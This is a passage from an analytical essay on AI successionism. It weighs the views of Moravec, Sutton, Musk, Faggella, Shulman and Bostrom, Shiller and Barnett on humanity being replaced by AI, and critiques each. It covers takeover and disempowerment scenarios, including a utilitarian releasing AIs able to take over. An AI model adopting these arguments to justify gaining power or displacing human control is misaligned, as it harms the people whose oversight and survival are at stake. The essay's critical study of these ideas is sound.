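Four details with two settings each make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios. With 1,600 respondents who each read one scenario, only 100 people read each one, but the researcher uses the whole sample to estimate the effect of each detail. To find out whether consent matters, the researcher compares the 800 people whose scenario included a vote with the 800 whose scenario didn't. The other three details are equally common in both groups, so they don't distort the comparison.

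If about 20% of respondents find their scenario acceptable, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 800 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 800) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors, at the usual 5% significance level. It would probably detect the effect of consent if 17% accepted succession without a vote and 23% accepted it with one, but it would probably miss an effect of two points.

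The design could also test whose consent counts by adding a version in which every adult on Earth agreed. That would make 24 scenarios, with about 533 people for each type of consent, and raise the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to about 6.9 points.

Respondents who click at random would do less damage here than in an ordinary poll, because their answers wouldn't depend on what they read. They would still distort the overall level of acceptance, so the 20% would remain doubtful. But if they made up a tenth of the sample, a true gap of 6 points among everyone else would shrink only to 5.4.

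Testing whether one detail changes the effect of another requires a much larger sample. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a vote should reassure people less when the change is slow, because later generations may be unable to reverse it. To test this, the study would compare the vote's effect among the 800 people who read about a slow change with its effect among the 800 who read about a fast one. The standard error doubles to 4 points, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. Detecting a difference of 5.6 points would take 6,400 respondents. The text they read would also need to say that later generations could not reverse the vote, since many respondents might otherwise assume it was reversible.

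## Which technologists see replacement by AI as the natural next step?

Most people who answer polls about AI have probably never thought about AI successors, but a few well-known technologists have for decades, and some of them approve of the idea. Their statements are easy to exaggerate, because several of these technologists mainly predict that AI will take over, and one of the most famous remarks is known only from the recollections of people who heard it at a party.

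The table shows the strongest attitude each person has expressed: expecting an outcome, tolerating it, judging it good, or trying to bring it about.

| Person | When | Attitude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 and 1999 | Judges replacement good | Own books |
| Hugo de Garis | 2000s | Wants to build the machines, dreads the result | Own writing |
| Larry Page | About 2015 | Judges it good, if the reports are right | Two listeners |
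| Robin Hanson | 2016 and 2023 | Expects it and argues for tolerating it | Own writing |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2017 | Expects it and is content with it | Recorded talk |
| Guillaume Verdon | 2022 | Wants to speed up the spread of intelligence, biological or not | Own text, under a pseudonym |
| Richard Sutton | 2025 | Expects it and judges it good, if it is voluntary | Recorded interview |
| Elon Musk | 2014 to 2026 | Expects machines to dominate, prefers coexistence | Own posts and interviews |

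### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human complexity within a century, then go far beyond it and displace the human race. He argued that people could be proud of these machines as their descendants. The book also describes a robot surgeon that copies a living brain into a computer layer by layer, so that people who didn't want to be left behind could merge with the machines.

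In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). He added that humans should give the machines every advantage and bow out once humans could no longer contribute. This is clear evidence of approval because Moravec stated the view himself, in print, more than once.

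Moravec's argument relies mostly on comparing machines to children, and I doubt the comparison supports it. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, so children don't normally cause their parents' generation to disappear. Human children also share their parents' basic feelings and needs without anyone having to design this, while a machine might share none of them. People who want their children to inherit the world mostly mean human children, whom Moravec's machines would also displace.

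Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for work on neural networks, also sees replacement by AI as a natural next step. In a TEDx talk published in 2017, he said that humans would not remain the crown of creation, and that this was fine because they were a small part of a much grander process leading the universe towards greater complexity. He expects advanced AIs to spread through space and be interested mostly in each other. Humans would lose their leading place in that future but might live on undisturbed.

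The economist Robin Hanson is a borderline case. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated human brains, but he presents it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In a 2023 essay in *Quillette*, Hanson argued that AIs would be humanity's descendants too, and that much of the fear of them is the old fear that later generations will have different values. His argument gives people a reason to tolerate being replaced, but not much reason to look forward to it.

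Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is probably the most powerful person to whom others attribute this view. Elon Musk again described their argument about it in a December 2026 interview, which Huxiu published in an edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In Musk's account, he said at his birthday party in Napa Valley that people had to make sure the future would include humans and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which side Page was on. Musk says this was the last straw, and that he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because the man in charge there didn't seem to care whether humanity survived.

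Max Tegmark heard Larry Page and Elon Musk argue at a party in Napa Valley and described the argument in *Life 3.0*. In his account, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Page accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

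Both accounts include the same insult, so Page very likely used it. But they are less independent than they seem, because Musk had given $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in 2015. Musk also has a competing AI company and an interest in how people remember the founding of OpenAI. The date of the quarrel is uncertain, since Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013 and other accounts put it in 2015. Page does not seem to have given his own version publicly.

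Page's use of the word "speciesist" doesn't by itself show that he accepted human extinction. People who call meat-eaters speciesist object to putting humans first, but they don't want animals to rule over humans. The word's meaning here depends on what Page was responding to. If Musk remembers correctly, Page was objecting to the demand that humans survive at all. If Tegmark's version is closer, Page was defending the moral standing of digital minds and was optimistic about how they would behave. He would then have approved of digital life taking the lead without necessarily accepting human extinction.

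### Awe and thermodynamics

Hugo de Garis, who had his audiences vote on godlike machines, counts himself among the Cosmists, who want to build them. He has written that the prospect fills him with religious awe and drives him on despite consequences that could be horrible. He has also written that he expects to die peacefully in bed but fears that his grandchildren may be killed in a war over whether to build the machines.

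De Garis wants to build the machines though he isn't confident that the result will be good for anyone he loves. He accepts a risk of extinction in order to create something magnificent, whereas Moravec accepts the displacement of humanity itself.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours the fastest possible growth of technology and intelligence. In 2022 he published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, Verdon claims that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it up. He infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this, and he gives e/acc the goal of helping the process along.

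The passage doesn't mention AI or replacing humans. Elsewhere in the text, Verdon says that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligence, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. He is trying to spread intelligence and doesn't insist that humans be the ones who spread.

The movement can't derive its goal from physics. A forest fire also releases stored energy and increases entropy, and nobody thinks that makes arson good. It also seems odd to try to accelerate an outcome that is already exponentially favoured, because if that claim about probability is true, the movement is barely needed. If people can stop the process, whether they should depends on what the resulting civilisation would be like, which we can't learn from thermodynamics.

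### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton offers a much more careful argument. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
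2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Some of the four steps are stronger than others, but Patel accepted them all, so the interview moved on to how people should feel about the conclusion.

Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, but Sutton's argument depends on the stronger claim that countries will never manage to stop AI at some level of ability. Countries have sometimes restricted a technology without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments could also control the supply of the most advanced computer chips, which very few companies can make. But a ban on superintelligence would have to last forever, and a single country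 or company could break it. Breaking it would probably get cheaper as hardware and methods improved. I think a long delay is possible and permanent prevention is doubtful, so Sutton's premise holds up reasonably well over centuries and less well over decades.

The prediction that researchers will work out intelligence is also plausible. Human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and AI has already come a very long way. Strictly speaking, though, succession doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Engineers can build a system that works without knowing how it works, and they have been doing that with large language models for years. (Sutton thinks those models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports.)

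There is no good reason to think that human-level intelligence is the limit for AI. Patel mentions AlphaGo, a Go program that could beat any human player, and AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. Whether researchers will build superintelligence depends partly on whether anybody stops them, so this step relies on the first one.

The claim I find hardest to accept as stated is that power goes to the most intelligent. It works when we compare species, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees, but much less well among people. The cleverest person in a country is rarely its president, and plenty of brilliant people work for less intelligent bosses. Intelligence helps someone get power if they want it and nobody has arranged things to prevent it. An AI could also manage a vast fortune for its owners, as a lawyer manages an estate, without being able to keep any of it.

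Sutton could borrow a better defence of this step from Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, in which AIs can end up with power without wanting it. That mechanism works only if competition continues, which again depends on whether people can coordinate.

Sutton says that his four claims "seem clear and sure to happen". Suppose that someone is a little less sure and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming that the claims before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then

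0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

A two-in-three chance of succession is far from certainty, whether people find it alarming or exciting. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, a person would need to be about 99.75% sure of each step.

Sutton concludes that AIs or augmented humans will hold the resources and power "over time," which could mean in 20 years or 2,000. This could happen through AI successors or through humans merging with AI. Even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that humans will die out, since ordinary people could live comfortably under machines.

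### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

In earlier talks, Sutton said that people should not resist succession. With Patel he was gentler and encouraged people to "think positively about it".

The inevitability of succession can't justify either piece of advice. Doctors treat patients even though every patient will die eventually, because it matters a great deal when and how people die. It also matters when and how succession happens, since Sutton himself says it could bring good outcomes, less good ones and bad ones. Someone who fully accepts the four steps could spend their life resisting the bad ones. At most, inevitability would make it pointless to try to prevent *every* form of succession forever.

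Sutton has separate reasons for being positive. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so working out intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. Another is that he sees designed entities as the fourth great stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars, and planets with life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have a child. He says designed minds would be minds "that we do understand", so people could deliberately improve them, and the minds could then design others.

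Present AI doesn't fit this description very well. Developers design the training process, but they mostly can't explain the inner workings of the system it produces. Patel raised this worry when he spoke of handing power quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". If such a system took over, the succession would lack the understanding that was supposed to make it a triumph. Coming later in a sequence also doesn't make a stage better than the ones before it, since the stars will eventually burn out and hardly anyone would call that an achievement.

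Sutton also says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they do, or to be horrified because they aren't us. He finds it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if it is, the many people who choose horror aren't making a mistake.

Patel pushed back several times in the interview. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and people would still be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them, so calling AIs our kin isn't enough. Sutton replied that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, and that a person's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks they are "pretty bad". His view fits the pattern in Schubert and colleagues' survey, in which people with lower hopes for humanity's future also thought extinction less bad. But his reply doesn't adequately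 answer Patel, because having little influence is a poor reason to give up what influence we have, and Sutton doesn't address the possibility that the successors will be monstrous.

Patel said that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first", and said people would do better to look after their own families and goals. He thought that telling the whole future how to develop was "kind of aggressive" and likely to cause conflict between people who want different futures.

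This seems backwards to me. If a few laboratories build superintelligence, they impose a future on everybody, including all the people who were quietly looking after their families. Sutton has since co-founded one such laboratory, Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital reports that it aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) that never stops learning from experience and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. This may contribute to succession, but it doesn't show that Sutton founded the company for that purpose.

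In their last exchange, Patel suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents manage to teach honesty without settling what true morality is. Sutton accepted this and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important.

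Sutton's condition that succession be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his four steps, which imply it will happen whatever people want. Most respondents to the Blue Rose poll rejected an AI-run world, so a transition that began tomorrow would fail that condition unless many people changed their minds first. He could reply that they will once they see what the AIs are like, but that would be another prediction, and he didn't argue for it in the interview.

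### Musk's bootloader

In 2014, Musk half expected AI to replace humanity and clearly didn't want it to. On 3 August, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted that he hoped people were not just a biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and is no longer needed once the main system has loaded. The full tweet, given in Quotewise's *Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence*, adds that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable".

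In early October 2026, Musk used the same image in a much more cheerful post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as recasting the old warning to suggest that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

Someone could reasonably read this as an endorsement of replacement. A bootloader succeeds once the main system is running, whatever happens to it afterwards. If humanity succeeds in the same way, its success doesn't depend on human survival. Musk had also dropped the word "unfortunately", which he had used earlier.

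There are several reasons to doubt that reading. Sending superintelligence to the stars is compatible with people staying alive on Earth or going along. IBTimes UK notes that Musk continued to raise concerns about AI safety, which would be puzzling if he no longer cared what happened to humans. The meaning of "superintelligence" had also just become less clear. Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that on 4 October Musk announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI", following an executive order by President Trump that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". So the post may have been about sending AI into space, an idea that would naturally appeal to the head of a rocket company.

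Musk's other statements from 2026 show his view better than one short post. In July he told The Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge within ten (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). On 20 October he told Isaacson that permanent human control of a far superior intelligence isn't feasible as a matter of engineering. According to Huxiu's summary in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another translated interview, he expects superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

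These are forecasts that humans will lose control, and Musk doesn't sound happy about them. He told Isaacson that AI still threatened human survival, but that no individual could stop the AI race, so he would rather take part than watch. He hopes to make AI curious and truth-seeking enough to find human civilisation worth keeping.

Musk came closest to answering the question directly on 1 December, in Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*. The interviewer asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans turned out to be a bootloader for digital intelligence. In Huxiu's translation, Musk replied that digital intelligence will outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that he doesn't think humans should therefore bow out. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, and that humans are adaptable and can serve as a backup. His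 favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also harshly criticised people who think the planet would be better off without humans, and suggested that they start with themselves.

The backup argument is a weak basis for human survival, because a backup would no longer be needed if machines proved perfectly reliable. Musk's liking for the *Culture* and his old complaint against Page don't depend on that argument, though. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports that in the same interview he compared people to gods who had made Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in their own image. Moravec also wrote of machines built in our image, but unlike Musk, he concluded that we should make way for them.

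Together, the statements suggest that Musk expects something like a handover, whether or not anyone agrees to it, but hopes for coexistence. The October post could mean that he has started to see some good in the outcome he used to dread. The post is weak evidence that he would accept a future without humans, and two months later he said he didn't want one.

### Does successionism spread because it is comforting?

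In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for changes of tone like Musk's that starts from an internal conflict among many AI developers. They know the argument that people would probably not stay in control of minds far more powerful than their own, yet they are working to build such minds and want to think of themselves as good people. They may also be sad that human achievements will soon look unimpressive, frightened that everyone will die, or reluctant to be on the losing side of history.

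Successionism relieves all of these feelings at once. If AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, the people building them are heroes, the future will be good, and nobody needs to grieve. Kulveit thinks people keep recombining old ideas and repeat the combinations that ease the tension. These old ideas include the claims that humans are just cruel apes, that favouring one's own species is a form of bigotry, that AIs are our children, and that progress can't be stopped. Moravec, Verdon and Sutton all provide examples.

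Kulveit's theory predicts that successionism will appeal most to people who are close to building advanced AI. Musk fits this fairly well, since he wrote "unfortunately" in 2014, before he had founded any AI company, and "success" after he had founded two. But Moravec published *Mind Children* when robots struggled to cross a cluttered room, so he can't have had much guilt to relieve. De Garis fits worst, because his belief seems to be the main source of his distress. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining why such ideas spread, not why people first came up with them.

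Kulveit lists ways to ease distress that are more popular than successionism, such as telling oneself that the risk is low or that it's better for the good guys to get there first. Musk's comments to Isaacson about taking part in the race are much closer to those.

None of this shows that successionism is false. Kulveit believes it is, but he says he is examining why the ideas spread, regardless of whether they are true. His theory can undermine the evidence from popularity. If AI developers would warm to succession whether or not it was a good idea, the fact that many of them have is very little evidence that it is one. The theory doesn't affect their arguments, and Sutton's fourth step would be just as weak if someone with no stake in AI had written it.

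One commenter on the essay complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write almost the same essay about AI safety. That seems right to me, since people who warn of catastrophe can also see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom, and had notes for a piece on them.

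Kulveit's direct objections to successionism are in an appendix, and they are less absolute than his tone suggests. He argues that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to risk destroying them permanently. But he allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after thinking it over. Sutton wants any change to be voluntary. They disagree mainly about whether humanity can wait. Kulveit wants people to put off the decision until they are fit to make it, but if the first step of Sutton's argument is right, nobody can make them wait.

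## Who would accept replacement only by AI with the right qualities?

Sutton expects AI to inherit the world, whatever that AI is like. Others could accept replacement, but only by an AI with certain qualities. They disagree about which qualities, so an AI that satisfied one of them could horrify another.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, wants developers to aim for a worthy successor to humanity. According to a WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he believes the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He wants this successor to have consciousness and autopoiesis. By autopoiesis he roughly means the ability to keep developing and to bring new kinds of value into the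 world.

Faggella would consider an AI that lacked either trait unworthy. A superintelligence that ran a thousand star systems but felt nothing would lack the first, and one that repeated the same blissful moment forever would lack the second. "Succession scenarios to avoid" was one topic of his January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published by NonZero Newsletter (2026).

The two traits don't include kindness to humans. Since the successor would decide the future of life, it could look after people, alter them or let them die out. Someone could require kindness before gladly giving way, but that would be their own added condition. The definition relies on each person's judgement, so people who would never gladly give way to any machine can conclude that no AI is worthy.

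The British cosmologist Martin Rees may require only that the AI be conscious. His episode of Faggella's podcast is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", though podcast titles tend to leave out qualifications. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella introduces him as believing that humanity is just a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence.

### The symposium in New York

Faggella has held at least two gatherings on the subject. About 100 guests came to one in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his boast that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He told WIRED that he organised the event because people at the big labs know that AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it.

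The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a later, invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers.

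In his talk, Faggella dismissed as silly any attempt to keep humanity in its present form. He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The audience applauded loudly.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company went further, saying it was okay if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. Unlike the researcher, the biologist wants at least a few humans to carry on in changed form.

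Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, was a rare dissenter. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, insisting that this option exists. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Samuel takes the symposium as a sign that successionism is not a fringe view. The guest list shows that the idea interests influential people. But Faggella chose the guests, nobody took a vote, and a person can attend or applaud a talk out of curiosity. Several attendees preferred to call themselves transhumanists, who want to improve humans and keep some version of them going. The symposium is good evidence that some people at AI companies hold these views, but not a reliable way to estimate how many do.

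Carson's objection is stronger than its reception suggests. Faggella's invitation to the San Francisco event ruled out AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", but people could keep AI as a tool for the next 200 years and let their descendants decide what to do after that. The best reply is that people might not be entitled to use a conscious AI as a tool. Carson could answer that developers should then build tools that feel nothing, which the lay audiences who prefer a "zombie" superintelligence would also like.

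### The argument from impartial welfare

Philosophers have reached a similar question through total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever experiences it. If a machine gets more wellbeing than a person from the same amount of energy, the theory implies that the energy should go to the machine.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". They list nine ways in which digital minds could become one. Some are mundane. Software is quick to copy, needs no housing and doesn't catch diseases. Others are more speculative, such as pleasures far more intense than any human can feel. Feeling pain more strongly than pleasure would have helped animals reproduce, since a few moments in a fire can end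 an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance.

In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. If a month is equally good for both, the digital minds produce 120 times as much wellbeing from the same energy.

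Not everyone who cares about wellbeing would add it up this way. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the original paper seems not to distinguish one digital mind that benefits more than any human could from a crowd of them that does so collectively. The difference doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, but someone who compares people's claims one at a time might give way to a single being with an enormous need and not to a billion beings with ordinary ones. Greater abilities needn't bring greater moral standing either. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that theories which base moral standing on such abilities should probably take an egalitarian form.

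Shulman and Bostrom accept that, if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian view would require people to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare three policies:

- A gives 100% of resources to humans.
- B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and may be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. They therefore want to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. Their preferred future contains super-beneficiaries and "a greatly flourishing human population".

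The first estimate is easy to check. If super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much wellbeing from each unit of resources as humans do, then C is worth

(0.9999 × *k* + 0.0001) / *k* = 0.9999 + 0.0001/*k*

as a share of B. With *k* = 120 this is 99.99%, as they say, while policy A is worth only 1/120, or 0.8%.

The second estimate depends on how much more wealth would improve people's lives once they were already rich. Suppose that AI made the economy a million times larger and the human population stayed the same. Humanity's 0.01% would then be 100 times everything it has today. If wealth beyond that point hardly improved anyone's life, C would be nearly as good for humans as A. But economists often assume that each tenfold increase in wealth improves life by the same amount. Then A would bring six such improvements and C only two, so C would give people a third of the possible gain. For C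 to give them 90% of it, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰, which would bring 40 improvements under A and 36 under C.

The growth also has to come first. The economy must grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equals what humanity has now. If it grew only tenfold, the same share would be a thousandth of today's output, and most people would starve.

### Shiller's gentle extinction

Unlike Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Derek Shiller supports replacing humanity with the right kind of AI. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and spend the resources on those creatures.

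Shiller assumes that humans will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. The argument starts from climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich themselves by badly harming future generations, even though different policies would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the damaged world would otherwise have had a better life. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that people should also *benefit* future generations greatly when doing so requires little sacrifice. Shiller concludes that if the next generation could be artificial and live much better lives, choosing that generation would be the decent thing to do.

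Shiller's conditions are that nobody forces the change on people alive at the time or asks anyone to commit suicide, and that couples who want human children may have them. Each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall to one person in 33 generations, or about 1,000 years. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, since they would have their artificial descendants for company.

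This permission to have children may undo the plan. If a small community kept having three or four children per couple, humanity would eventually start growing again, and Shiller would not let anyone stop them. His proposal can therefore succeed only if practically everyone agrees with it for centuries. He also accepts that humanity could keep a token number of people for diversity, in which case humans would never go extinct.

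One objection is that technology could perfect humans instead. Shiller replies that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing an old one, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. The second point is stronger, because people will always need food, even if AI becomes very good at medicine.

Shiller may not want any of this to happen. He writes that readers may take the argument as a *reductio*, which shows that something must be wrong with the assumptions because they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. But he ends by suggesting that humanity should have the grace to step aside, so he seems to take the conclusion seriously.

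### Barnett and the asteroid

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes the narrower claim that a common safety argument for delaying AI would hold if the threat were an asteroid but does not hold for AI. The argument is that even a small cut in the risk of human extinction is worth almost any delay, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. An asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that wiped out humanity could go on to fill the galaxy with beings whose lives were worth living. An impartial utilitarian has no built-in reason to prefer that those beings be human, so anyone who considers the two losses equal must have some other reason, which Barnett suspects is a preference for their own species.

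Barnett cautions that AI killing the people alive at the time would be a moral disaster for them, however well the AIs lived afterwards. But he thinks concern for living people often counts against delaying advanced AI, because it could cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. He considers speeding up AI the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction from it below about 15%. He agrees that delay makes sense for those who think the risk is very high.

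He also grants that a utilitarian could have good reasons to prefer humans, for example if AIs weren't conscious. But he thinks people rarely argue for this properly, and that an AI civilisation could as easily be better than a human one as worse, so the utilitarian should suspend judgement.

That uncertainty seems to support waiting more than Barnett's position. Replacing humanity can't be undone if AIs turn out to feel nothing, while people who wait can still build a successor if they learn that AIs can flourish. The value of waiting depends on how much people would learn in the meantime, and Barnett could fairly reply that millions would die of curable diseases during the delay.

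### "Suicidal compassion"

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, attacks this whole line of thought. It calls utilitarianism a greater threat to humanity than e/acc because utilitarianism sounds kind. It dismisses the 0.01% share as a terrarium for humans, and predicts that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

The prediction correctly describes the theory. In the example above, B ranks slightly above C even when keeping humans requires nothing beyond their share of resources. Humans contribute less than a millionth of the total wellbeing in C, so a strict total utilitarian would give up that contribution for almost any improvement elsewhere.

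The defenders' best reply is that hardly anyone should be so strict. Shulman and Bostrom propose C partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality. Suppose that someone gives a probability *q* to the ordinary human perspective, on which C scores 0.9 and B scores nothing, and the rest to total utilitarianism. C does better than B if

0.9 × *q* > 0.0001 × (1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above roughly one in 9,000. Philosophers disagree about whether scores from different moral theories can go on one scale like this. Still, anyone with even slight doubts about utilitarianism has a strong reason to keep the humans, because keeping them is so cheap.

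The essay's practical objection, that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee the terrarium, is harder to answer. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian who thought this would waste most of the future's value might release AIs that could take over, and accept some risk of extinction. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing control to AIs that reflect on moral questions. The argument is that locking in something like current human values probably misses almost all possible value. It is mainly about whether to hand over control, not when, so a supporter can consistently wait for the public to agree, but can also get impatient.

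Shulman and Bostrom address part of this problem, though nothing they propose would restrain an impatient employee at an AI company. They write that it is easier to describe a good compromise than to keep one side from trampling the other later, when digital minds could vastly outnumber and outvote people. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans, but they worry about whether it is right to engineer someone's wishes in advance.

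AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. Parents may then put their own child before a stranger, and humanity may put itself before AIs. Shulman and Bostrom had already raised the difficulty for such theories that AIs working as people's advisers and assistants could be closer to them than human strangers on the other side of the world. Eigenism might imply, for example, that a widower who talks to an AI every evening should favour it over most of humanity.

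### Valuable to whom?

Samuel objects to Faggella's cosmic point of view, arguing that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". In Samuel's view, it makes no difference to the universe whether the future belongs to humans or machines, so people have no duty to give up their place.

Faggella's defenders can accept the premise. If AIs are conscious, they are someone too, and their lives are valuable to them. Samuel's principle no more justifies ignoring them than it justifies one country ignoring the wellbeing of another. Defenders can also appeal to value for humans. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that building artificial beings could make people's own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after theirs.

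However, these replies show only that AIs might matter and that people might be glad to have made them. Parents are glad to have children without wanting to be replaced by them. To defend replacement, someone must also show that the AIs' interests outweigh humanity's wish to continue, and Samuel's objection implies that they must do so without a neutral judge. The objection applies most strongly to the researcher on the hotel balcony, who said he was fine with human extinction "on the cosmic level", and least to Shulman and Bostrom, who want both humans and AIs to flourish.

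### The conditions compared

Some people would accept an AI successor only as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved, but they suggest planning for a successor that could pass on that value if humanity faced extinction, for example from an incurable virus. *Why I am not a successionist* makes the same exception. The others would accept or consider AI successors even if humanity were in no danger.

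| | Must the AI be conscious? | What must it value? | Must people agree? | May it kill people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Yes | Not fixed, but it must keep creating new value | They should gladly prefer it, with no vote specified | The two traits don't rule it out |
| Shulman and Bostrom (sharing, not replacement) | Assumed, though some theories of wellbeing don't need it | Protecting humans' share | They want a compromise acceptable to both sides | No, humans should flourish |
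| Shiller | Assumed | Care, loyalty and respect, without human vices | Yes, nobody may force them | No |
| Barnett's impartial utilitarian | It matters if wellbeing depends on it | Whatever produces wellbeing | Only if it affects wellbeing | It would be a disaster for the victims, but the future could still be good |

Consciousness is the closest thing to a shared condition for accepting replacement, but it may also be the hardest to check. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that people could never know whether they had created an artificial mind. If so, people might hand over the world to an AI that talked convincingly about joy but felt none, and nobody would be left to notice. Faggella and Shiller would both regard that as a terrible mistake.

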